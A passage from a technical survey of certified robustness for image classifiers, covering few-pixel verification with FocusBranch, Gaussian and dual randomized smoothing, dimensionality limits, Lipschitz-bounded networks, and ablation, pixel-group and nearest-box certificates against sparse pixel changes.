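|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD verified 100 of the 740 candidates at five pixels. Both it and the top-t version would probably have done better with the five hours per image that earlier experiments allowed.

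FocusBranch's 87% success rate at five pixels is higher than its certified accuracy because the candidates exclude images that attacks had already made the network misclassify. The evaluation covered 1,100 pairs of a network and an image, across 11 networks. The networks classified 1,058 of these correctly, and known attacks that changed at most five pixels ruled out 318 of the 1,058. Over all 1,100 pairs, the certified accuracy is 58% for FocusBranch, 34% for CoVerD with the top-t bound and 9% for the original CoVerD.

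The advantage was larger on fully connected networks, where FocusBranch verified 367 of 421 candidates at five pixels and CoVerD with top-t verified 179. On convolutional networks the figures were 274 and 196 of 319. The planner chose a starting level below t less often for convolutional networks. Deng and colleagues attribute this to how the verifier represents convolutions, in which each neuron depends on only a small region of the image. Another reason may be that below level t, at least one changed pixel can be anywhere in the image, and the one-pixel results show that on most convolutional networks the linear bounds often fail even when only one pixel can change.

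Not all of the improvement comes from the new branching rules. FocusBranch also checks many nodes in a single batch on the graphics processor, which CoVerD with top-t cannot do. An experiment on a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons gives an idea of how much each part contributes. Of 70 candidates at five pixels, the verifiers proved the following numbers:

| Verifier | Verified, of 70 |
|---|---|
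| CoVerD with top-t | 31 |
| FocusBranch, always starting at level t | 56 |
| FocusBranch, always starting at level 0 | 49 |
| FocusBranch, with its planner | 61 |

When FocusBranch starts at level t, it can use only the same kind of blocks as CoVerD, but it still verified 25 more images. Batching and other implementation differences therefore seem to account for most of the gain on this network, and the choice of level seems to account for the remaining five images. Deng and colleagues picked this network because the planner chose a fairly even mix of starting levels on it, so the new rules may matter less on convolutional networks.

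Training also makes a difference. Five of the six fully connected networks were trained against changes to a few pixels. The sixth was not, but it has the same design as one of the five. At five pixels, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 candidates on the specially trained network of this pair and 47 of 68 on the sixth network. At six pixels, it verified 29 of 60 and 13 of 59, respectively.

The CIFAR-10 test was much smaller. It used ten images, one network with 4,852 neurons and only three changed pixels (nine input numbers). The network classified nine images correctly, and known attacks ruled out all but five of them. FocusBranch verified four of the five within 30 minutes each. For CoVerD with top-t, Deng and colleagues used published running times from another machine and counted three images as verified within the same limit. A difference of one image on different hardware is weak evidence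 about which verifier is better.

Most of the networks were small. The fully connected ones had 384 to 1,536 neurons, and all but one of the convolutional ones had 3,604 to 4,852. The exception was an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons. Deng and colleagues tested it separately on ten images, with three changed pixels and a one-hour limit. FocusBranch verified eight of the nine candidates, and CoVerD with top-t verified seven.

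Larger networks will probably require tighter bounds as well as better ways to divide up the pixels. FocusBranch uses fixed lines to bound each ReLU, whereas α,β-CROWN adjusts the lines' slopes for each problem. Deng and colleagues note that a similar adjustment could tighten the bound on every node, but each node would then take longer to check. Another approach replaces the classifier with a vote over partly hidden images, which avoids the search through pixel sets.

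## Whole-image changes, certified by Gaussian smoothing

Smoothed classifiers that hide pixels are suited to defending against attackers who change only a few pixels. Gaussian smoothing instead adds random noise to every pixel in copies of the image and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. It certifies an L2 radius, so the prediction holds even if an attacker changes every pixel, provided the total change stays within that radius. The proof uses only the outcome of the vote and works for networks of any size and design.

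Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent noise to each of the image's d numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g outputs the label that the base model f returns most often on these noisy copies. If f returns label A with a probability p above one half, g keeps this label under every change shorter than

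R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of p = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 0.99 and R is about 0.50. Increasing p to 0.99 would raise R to 1.16.

A more general formula also uses the runner-up's share p_B and gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Most implementations set p_B to 1 − p, which reduces this to the shorter formula, σΦ⁻¹(p).

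### Why the vote changes slowly

An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. The proof uses only f's vote share, so it must cover the worst base model with that share. Such a model gives label A to the copies whose likelihood falls by the largest factor after the shift, and label B to the rest. That factor depends only on a copy's position along the direction of δ, so a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the two labels.

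Along that direction the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, and the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, label A still has a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 0.3 cannot push the share below 0.65.

Base models with such a flat boundary exist, so p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For linear base models, the radius is exact. Model A from the section on linear classifiers has a margin of 2 and weights of length 1. With σ = 0.5, the noise gives its margin a standard deviation of 0.5, so the vote share is Φ(4), or 99.997%, and R is 2. Model B has the same margin but weights of length 5, so its vote share is Φ(0.8), or 79%, and R is 0.4. Both radii match the exact L2 bounds.

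### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, p has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence limit on p. If this limit exceeds one half, it replaces p in the radius formula. Otherwise the procedure abstains. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the network labels 84,000 of the fresh copies A, the limit is about 0.836 and R drops from 0.50 to 0.49.

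The number of sampled copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the cap is 2.5σ.

Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Choosing a label takes fewer copies than certifying it. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit these abstentions, because a change slightly shorter than R may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains, even though the full vote would still favour the original label.

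The base model also has to classify very noisy images. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, over 50 times the certified radius of 0.50. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base models on images with added noise. A larger σ increases the radius for a given vote share but hides more of the image, which tends to lower the share.

The formula requires the share among all noisy copies. Some systems discard copies on which the base model has low confidence, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that using the share among the remaining copies can give a false certificate. In the paper's example, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the system keeps only copies below −1 (label 0) or above 1 (label 1). At an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the remaining copies have label 0, and the formula gives a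 radius of 0.19, but the label changes at zero, which is 0.1 away.

Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this. The two labels then have shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula with p_B gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also prove that the uncorrected formula is safe if the kept region is convex.

### One radius shared among the free dimensions

The conversion from an L2 radius to a uniform budget also works for part of an image. If the attacker may alter only k numbers, a certificate with radius R covers any change below R/√k in each of them. The table gives this budget for R = 0.5.

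| Free part of the image | Free dimensions, k | Budget for each |
|---|---|---|
| One colour pixel | 3 | 73.6/255 |
| 5×5 colour patch | 75 | 14.7/255 |
| Whole CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 2.3/255 |
| Whole ImageNet image, 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.33/255 |

The budget depends on the number of free dimensions but not on their position. One L2 certificate therefore covers all 784 positions of a 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, as well as every other set of 75 channel values. A defender who knows the patch's position can add noise only there. The formula still holds for changes confined to the patch, and the base model should tolerate a larger σ because the rest of the image is clean.

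As with greyscale pixels, R = 0.5 does not cover every possible change to a single colour pixel. Going from black to white changes a colour pixel by √3, or about 1.73, and an attacker can change even a mid-grey pixel by up to 0.87.

For comparison, changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of L2 length 1.74. This attack can change all 3,072 numbers in the image, while the one-pixel attack can change only three, but an L2 certificate must have almost the same radius to cover either.

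Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, choosing the best σ for each radius. The last two columns give these radii converted to the other perturbation sets.

| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Uniform ε covered | Arbitrary colour pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.33/255 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.66/255 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 1.3/255 | 1 |
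| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 2.0/255 | 2 |

They describe a radius of 1.0 in terms that make it sound larger, as enough to change one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Those figures assume that only one colour channel changes in each pixel. If all three change by the same amount, the limits fall to 147 and 4.7 steps per channel.

An arbitrary 5×5 patch can produce a change of length 8.7. Certifying that radius with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 2.3, more than twice the full range from black to white.

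Non-Gaussian noise can work better against concentrated changes. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) draws the noise for each number uniformly from an interval and certifies a limit on the total change (the L1 norm). Changing one colour pixel adds at most 3 to this total, so a certificate for 3.5 covers any such change. Certified accuracy at 3.5 on ImageNet was 28%, or 41% with training that rewards stable outputs under noise. The L2 certificates in the table cover an arbitrary change to one pixel on only 19% of the images.

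### Limits in high dimensions

An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so if every value changes by the same amount, the same L2 radius allows a change only one-seventh as large. Two papers from 2020 prove that, under certain assumptions, using a different kind of noise cannot avoid this loss.

Both papers measure a change by its L_q length, (|δ₁|^q + … + |δ_d|^q)^(1/q), which is the Euclidean length when q = 2. As q grows, the largest single change counts for more, and in the uniform case, q = ∞, only the largest counts.

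Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise is independent in each dimension and follows the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. They also assume that the winning label's share p is at least one half. The largest L_q radius that holds for every base model with shares p and p_B is then at most

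σ/(2√2) · d^(1/q − 1/2) · (1/√(1 − p) + 1/√p_B).

For q above 2 this limit shrinks as d grows, and for q = ∞ it shrinks as 1/√d. The proof uses a base model whose output depends only on the sum of all the numbers in the image. An attacker who adds ε to each number raises the sum by εd. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because the independent noise terms partly cancel. An ε on the order of σ/√d is therefore enough to change the label.

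On a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.84 and 0.16, this limit is a uniform ε of 4.1/255. Gaussian noise already certifies 2.3/255, so no other noise of this kind could double that at the same σ and shares. For noise drawn uniformly from an interval, Kumar and colleagues prove a much lower limit, which is 0.14/255 in this example.

Yang and colleagues do not require independent noise, and even let its distribution depend on the image. They impose two conditions:

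- Robustness: if a label's share at an image is at least 1/2 + s, its share is still at least one half at every image within distance ε, whatever the base model.
- Accuracy: for any two images at least 1 apart, some base model has vote shares that differ by at least ℓ.

Without the accuracy condition, enough noise would make every label stable but useless. If s is small enough compared with ℓ, they prove that ε is at most a constant times d^(1/q − 1/2) for q above 2. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, so other noise distributions can improve only the constant.

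These theorems limit certificates that use only vote shares, because such a certificate has to hold for every base model with those shares. Those models include the sum-based classifier in Kumar and colleagues' proof, even if the real network is nothing like it. A verifier that examines the network's weights can rule that classifier out, so the limits don't apply to bound propagation, which certified 35% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 for the CNN-7 network.

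### Larger noise, split images and extra information

Cohen and colleagues argue that σ can grow with resolution. In a 224×224 image, 16 pixels show roughly what one pixel shows in a 56×56 image of the same scene. Averaging those 16 pixels divides the noise by four, so the base model can tolerate a σ four times as large. R and √d then both grow fourfold, so the uniform budget stays the same.

The accuracy condition in Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out this solution. In the uniform case, the condition covers pairs of images that differ in a single number, and a much larger σ would hide that difference. The condition may be too strict for photographs, since one pixel rarely decides what a photograph shows, though Yang and colleagues call it very mild. The averaging argument also has a weakness, because it assumes the classifier does not need the finer detail in the larger image.

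Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split the pixels between two smaller images and use a separate base model for each. The final label is the one with the highest total vote share. If label A has shares p₁ and p₂, the L2 radius for the original image is

(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.84 in both halves, the radius is 0.70 instead of 0.50. However, each base model sees only half the pixels, so its share will probably be lower. If both shares fall to 0.76, the advantage disappears. Linear model A gains nothing either, because each half has half the margin, and both methods give a radius of 2. Xia and colleagues report better accuracy and larger radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that neural networks lose less than linear model A does from seeing half the pixels.

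The paper presents dual smoothing as a remedy for an L2 limit that falls as 1/√d. That limit also contains the typical length of the noise, which grows as σ√d, so the limit falls only if σ shrinks as d grows, as it does in the paper's plot, where σ is set to 1/√d. With σ fixed, the ordinary radius σΦ⁻¹(p) does not depend on d, and dual smoothing increases it by a factor of at most √2 for the same vote shares. Converting either radius to a uniform budget still gives a result that falls as 1/√d.

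A more direct way to avoid the limits is to collect more information than one vote share. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adds a second vote with noise from a different, truncated distribution. This vote can rule out the flat boundary, which is the worst case when only one vote share is known. Suppose the first vote gives p = 0.84, and every copy with noise half as long as usual gets label A. A flat boundary would mislabel about 2% of those copies, so the base model's boundary cannot be flat, and the method may be able to prove a larger radius.

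Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, report that this method can certify L2 radii that grow as √d. At that rate, the uniform budget would no longer shrink with dimension. The result depends on assumptions about the base model, and the second vote adds computation. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that uses much more information about the base model but runs 100 times slower. They also suggest looking for noise designed for many classes, since their theorem considers only two at a time.

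### Cheaper votes

Recent work on smoothing tries to reduce the number of noisy copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 2,000 copies per image as its baseline. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5, this gives a certified accuracy of 56.08% at an L2 radius of 0.14. A change of that size, spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in an image, alters each by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

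Their faster method learns a threshold from a set of sample images, then approves or rejects a new image after one extra run of the network. Choosing the label still takes 50 runs, so the total is 51 instead of 2,000. The method approves 56.11% of images, while the full vote certifies 70.06%, and both figures include images with wrong labels. The method's guarantee is also weaker because it doesn't apply to any particular image. It says that, on average, at most 5% of future images are approved even though an attack has changed their label.

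*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the noisy runs with a calculation. The method approximates the network by a linear function near the image, calculates how the noise would spread the network's scores, and samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result. The paper reports almost ten times less computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

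Lin and colleagues say that the certificates remain valid. Their confidence interval accounts for the random sampling, but the fitted distribution may differ from the real vote. The linear approximation is most reliable when the noise is small, and smoothing uses large noise. A proof about the real vote would also need a bound on the approximation error.

### Networks with a limited rate of change

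The smoothing theorem also limits how fast an output can change. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the image moves. Label A keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) reaches zero, so the attacker must move the image by at least σΦ⁻¹(p) to remove that majority.

Some networks have a similar limit built in, so they need no noise or vote. If the margin m(x) over a rival class changes by at most K per unit of L2 distance, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, it stays positive for every change to the input shorter than m(x)/K. The certified radius is the smallest of these values over all rival classes. Certifying an input takes one run of the network and has no sampling error.

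The hard part is finding a small K. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid K, but it may be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they preserve every distance, so the product of their constants is 1 no matter how many there are.

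Training orthogonal layers used to be slow, and most networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. Its training method updates each weight matrix by multiplying it by a matrix that is very nearly a rotation. Small errors accumulate, so at the end of each epoch the method replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

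LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that if a convolution on a single channel wraps around at the image's edges and preserves all distances, it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels one step up, down, left or right, and the orthogonal layers mix them.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt improves certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. Hu and colleagues also claim the best clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and report that results kept improving as the models got larger.

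Smoothing can still certify more images if the extra computation is acceptable. At the radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues certify 56.08% of images and compare this with 35.0% for a Lipschitz-bounded network from 2023, which needs only one run per image. The two networks have different architectures, and the Lipschitz-bounded one predates LipNeXt, so the current gap may be smaller.

Converting LipNeXt's certificates to other perturbation sets weakens them as much as it weakens smoothing's. A network can avoid this for uniform changes if its design limits how fast the margin changes relative to the largest change in any single input value. The margin divided by that limit is then a certified uniform ε.

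## Scattered pixels, certified by voting over hidden inputs

Gaussian smoothing gives only weak guarantees against an attacker who can turn single pixels from black to white, because even one such change is large in L2 distance. Instead of adding noise, Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation keeps k of an image's d pixels, chosen at random, and hides the rest. A base model trained on such images labels many randomly ablated copies of the input, and the smoothed classifier outputs the most common label. An attacker who changes five pixels can influence only the copies that show at least one of them, however much each pixel changes.

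### How far a few pixels can move the vote

Suppose an attacker changes ρ pixels. If a random draw of k pixels includes none of them, the ablated copies of the original and the altered image are identical, and the base model gives both the same label. Only draws that include a changed pixel can therefore change the vote. Of the C(d, k) possible draws, C(d − ρ, k) avoid all ρ pixels, so the vote share of any label changes by at most

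Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k).

If a label has a share p of the vote and p − Δ is above one half, it keeps its majority.

This proof does not depend on which pixels the attacker picks, so a single vote covers all 2.4×10¹² sets of five pixels in an MNIST image.

For an MNIST image with k = 45, a draw misses one particular pixel with probability 739/784, or about 94%. It misses eight particular pixels with probability

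(739/784) · (738/783) · … · (732/777) ≈ 0.62.

Δ is therefore about 0.38, and the winning label needs more than 88% of the vote. With 11 changed pixels Δ is 0.48, and with 12 it is 0.51, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than 11 pixels. This cap is roughly 0.69·d/k, so it depends on the share of pixels that remain visible, not on the size of the image.

There are too many draws to run them all, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote in the same two steps as for Gaussian noise, using 1,000 random copies and then 10,000, with a 5% chance of error. When they repeated the MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the median certificates stayed the same.

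The base model also has to distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi encode each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which matches no real shade. Filling hidden pixels with the dataset's average grey instead works almost as well, lowering the median certificate on MNIST from eight pixels to seven and leaving the one on CIFAR-10 at seven.

### Fewer visible pixels

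The median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified. The table compares it with the cap, which follows from the formula for Δ.

| Dataset | Visible pixels, k | Clean accuracy | Cap for a unanimous vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 32.32% | 101 | none |
| MNIST | 25 | 93.05% | 21 | 5 |
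| MNIST | 45 | 96.72% | 11 | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.75% | 5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.41% | 27 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.25% | 9 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.22% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.75% | 69 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.00% | 34 | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.50% | 17 | 11 |

Showing fewer pixels gives the attacker less influence but makes images harder for the base model to classify. To certify eight changed pixels on MNIST, the winning label needs 73% of the vote when k = 25 pixels are visible and 88% when k = 45. At k = 100, no share is enough. But with 25 pixels visible, the base model mislabels more copies, so fewer images reach even the lower threshold. The median certificate peaks at k = 40 to 45, while clean accuracy keeps rising with k.

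Smoothing lowers accuracy more on colour photographs. Without smoothing, the same kind of network classifies 93.02% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, 15 points more than the smoothed classifier at k = 75. Levine and Feizi suggest that each pixel matters more in CIFAR-10 because the images are complex but small. The base model also overfits, even though training rarely repeats an ablation of the same image. At k = 75, it correctly labels 99.33% of ablated training images but only 74.08% of ablated test images.

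On ImageNet, an ordinary network reaches 76.15% accuracy. The medians in the table come from 400 images and are low partly because the classifier mislabels so many of them. Among the images it certifies with the right label, the median certificate is 63 pixels at k = 500, 33 at k = 1,000 and 16 at k = 2,000. These values are close to the caps of 69, 34 and 17, so the vote is almost unanimous for a typical image in this group. A better network could label more images correctly, but it could hardly improve these certificates unless it used fewer pixels.

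The method assumes that a small random sample of pixels usually reveals the class. This assumption fails for the linear model B, which relies on only four of its 100 pixels. If ten pixels remain visible, 65% of the copies hide all four, leaving the model with no information it can use.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier at k = 45. The median attack had to change 31 pixels before the classifier gave a wrong label or abstained, compared with 9 for an unprotected network and 22 for the best earlier defence they list. The true median robustness is therefore between 8 and 31 pixels. The attack did not use gradients and ran on only 275 images, so a stronger one might need fewer changes.

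### Random values instead of hidden pixels

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) keep each input value with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with a different value chosen at random. As in the proof for Gaussian noise, the worst-case base model gives the winning label to the noisy copies whose likelihood falls most after the attack.

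Calculating that model's vote share after the attack takes much longer than using the formula for Δ. At ImageNet size, it takes about four days for each noise level and each number of changed values, but the results apply to any image and model.

The random-value method of Lee and colleagues also gives weaker certificates. Levine and Feizi report a median of eight pixels on MNIST, against four for the random-value method, and 16 pixels on ImageNet, against a single colour channel of one pixel. Lee and colleagues arguably had the easier task on MNIST, because they rounded every pixel to black or white, which left the attacker fewer options.

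Random values do worse because the base model can't tell which ones are real. Levine and Feizi illustrate this at ImageNet size, counting each colour channel separately. If the noise method keeps each value with probability 0.1, certifying one changed value takes a vote share of 59.6%. At the same threshold, ablation can show 14,521 of the 150,528 values, slightly fewer than the noise method keeps on average. Yet each ablated copy carries about 116,000 bits of information about the image, and each noisy copy only about 51,000. (The calculation assumes that all images are equally likely, which is not true of photographs.)

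Lee and colleagues also measured how much robustness their certificates fail to prove. They tried every possible change to one or two pixels in MNIST images and compared the resulting accuracy with the certified accuracy.

| Changed pixels | Certified | Robust, by exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

Their bound is the tightest that can be derived from the vote share alone, so closing the gap at two pixels would require more information about the base model.

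### The runner-up and the top three labels

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends ablation to classifiers that return several labels. The certificate proves that the correct label stays among the top m labels.

To push label A out of the top m, an attacker has to lift m rivals above it. The attacker controls at most a share Δ of the copies, and each copy casts one vote, so the rivals have to divide these votes among themselves. Take the m rivals with the most votes, and let S_t be the combined share of the t weakest of them. After the attack, at least one of these t has no more than (S_t + Δ)/t. Label A therefore stays in the top m if

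p_A − Δ > (S_t + Δ)/t for at least one t from 1 to m.

Suppose A has 50% of the vote and its three strongest rivals have 20%, 15% and 10%. To stay in first place, A needs Δ below 0.15, which covers two changed pixels on MNIST at k = 45. To stay in the top three, the condition with t = 3 allows Δ up to about 0.26, which covers five pixels.

Jia and colleagues prove that this bound is tight for a single label and almost tight for several labels, where a proof based only on vote shares could certify at most one more pixel. Both results require mild conditions on the shares.

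The tests used 500 images from each dataset and 100,000 copies of each image, and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. The table gives certified accuracy when the attacker changes one or five colour pixels. The figures in the Gaussian row are converted from L2 certificates.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 1 pixel | ImageNet, 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.8% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
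| Random values | 18.8% | 0.0% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Ablation | 70.4% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| Ablation, runner-up estimated separately | 74.6% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 60.8% |
| Ablation, correct label in the top three | 88.6% | 78.0% | 74.0% | 69.2% |

For a single label, the new bound itself makes almost no difference. The improvement in the fourth row comes from estimating the runner-up's share from the votes instead of setting it to 1 − p.

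### One small network for each group of pixels

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) replace the random draws with a fixed split of the pixels into T groups that don't overlap. They train a separate small network on each group and let the T networks vote. Changing a pixel affects only one network, so it can move at most one vote from the winner to a rival and reduce the winner's lead by at most two. If ties go to the winner, the label therefore cannot change when the number of changed pixels is at most half the lead. Because there are only T networks, all of them can be run, so the vote count is exact and the certificate has no sampling error.

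Votes for labels in third place or lower do not help the winner in this count. Hammoudeh and Lowd use them in a run-off between the two leading labels, where each network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose ten networks give A five votes, B three and C two. A leads by two, which certifies one pixel. If both networks that voted for C prefer A to B, A wins the run-off by seven to three, enough to withstand two changed pixels. The certificate must also show that the attacker cannot push A out of the run-off, or lift C into it and have C beat A. If the networks that voted for B prefer A to C and ties go to A, neither can happen with two changes, so the run-off certifies two pixels.

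| Method | CIFAR-10: median, clean accuracy | Time | MNIST: median, clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation with the bound of Jia and colleagues | 10 pixels, 64.7% | 5.4 s | 10 pixels, 93.1% | 0.68 s |
| Pixel groups, tuned for the largest median | 13 pixels, 62.4% | 0.0073 s | 12 pixels, 87.2% | 0.0029 s |
| Pixel groups, at the same median as ablation | 10 pixels, 75.0% | | 10 pixels, 96.1% | |

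The ablation medians are higher than Levine and Feizi's seven and eight, probably because estimating the runner-up separately makes it practical to show fewer pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd's best ablation settings showed only 15 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 25 on MNIST. With so few pixels, the correct label often has less than half the vote but may still be well ahead of the runner-up.

Fixed groups probably do better because each network always sees the same pixels and can specialise in them, and because the pixels are evenly spaced. Choosing evenly spaced groups instead of random ones raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 points on MNIST. The counting argument does not explain the advantage. With 60 groups on MNIST, each network sees about 13 pixels, and an attacker who changes 12 pixels controls at most 12 of the 60 votes, or 20%. With random draws of 13 pixels, the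 same attacker would influence only 18% of the copies.

With 180 groups, the method still certifies 41.60% of CIFAR-10 images when the attacker can change any 24 pixels, while ablation certifies 37.31%.

The certificate also covers tampering with the training data. If an attacker changes the same 12 pixel positions in every training image and in the test image, at most 12 of the networks receive any altered data. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each sensor supplies one input feature, so an attacker who controls one sensor can corrupt that feature in every record. Ablation offers no guarantee in this case, because its certificate assumes a clean training set. The guarantee for pixel groups still assumes correct training labels.

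The method suits tabular data with unrelated columns because the networks can be replaced by other models, such as decision trees. For predicting temperature to within 3°C from 128 features, the median certificate covered four features, and for predicting house prices it covered three, compared with one for ablation on both tasks. Part of this gain could come from the choice of model, because the ablation baseline used linear models, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their method still did better when they restricted it to linear models.

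On images, training takes about ten times as long as for ablation at the settings with the best medians, although the networks can train in parallel. The split also loses any information that depends on pixels in different groups, since no network receives them together.

### Nearest boxes

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) certifies robustness to sparse changes without voting. Its classifier, Box-NN, stores a list of labelled boxes, each with an interval for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels that lie outside their intervals, and the image gets the label of the nearest box.

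Changing one pixel can change each distance by at most one. If the nearest box is at distance d₁ and the nearest box with another label is at d₂, the label cannot change when fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 pixels are changed. For example, if d₁ = 10 and d₂ = 37, then after 13 changes the first distance is at most 23 and the second is at least 24, so the label stays the same. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the boxes.

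Box-NN's median certificate on MNIST is 13 pixels, one more than for pixel groups with a run-off. On Fashion-MNIST it is 22, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's ablation. But the voting methods certify more images when the attacker may change only a few pixels. Box-NN is also hard to train. The number of pixels outside a box changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, so training instead uses how far each pixel lies outside its interval. Pal and colleagues say that learning good boxes becomes harder on more complicated datasets, and they give results only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

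### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal and colleagues designed Box-NN after asking what the data must look like for any classifier to resist sparse changes. Consider images with n numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose that some classifier has an error of at most η even when an attacker changes any s of the numbers. They prove that, for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − η of the images lies in a region with a volume of at most

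C·exp(−s²/n).

Here C is 1/(1 − v), where v is the volume of all inputs to which the classifier gives that class's label.

The proof uses the fact that if a set fills a fair part of a high-dimensional cube, nearly every point in the cube can be moved into the set by changing at most a few times √n of its n coordinates. The inputs that get other labels form such a set, so when s is large, only a small part of the cube can be more than s coordinate changes away from them.

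The condition is weak at the sizes that current methods certify. For MNIST, √n is 28, and with s = 13 the exponential is 0.81, so the region may fill 81% of the cube or more. At s = 100 the exponential falls to about three millionths. Real images probably meet even that condition easily, because a box in which each of the 784 pixels varies over an interval of width 0.2 has a volume of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸.

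The sufficient condition for robustness requires the classes' regions to be separated as well as small in volume, because small regions can still overlap. Suppose each class has a region that contains at least a fraction 1 − η of the class's images, and at most a fraction γ of the class's images lie within 2s changes of another class's region. Then some classifier has an error of at most η + γ under any s changes. This classifier assigns a class's label to every input within s changes of that class's region, except inputs that are also within s changes of another class's region.

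This theorem shows that a robust classifier exists but not how to learn one. The regions may have complicated shapes, and Box-NN approximates them with boxes because the distance to a box is easy to compute.

### Unequal changes and mixed inputs

Ablation counts every changed pixel alike, but some data need finer limits. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) considers binary inputs and sets separate limits on how many zeros an attacker may turn into ones and how many ones into zeros. Its classifier outputs a set of labels that should contain the correct label with a chosen probability. At test time only the altered input is available, so the proof works backwards from it to the unknown original. This swaps the two limits, because undoing a change from zero to one means changing a one back to zero.

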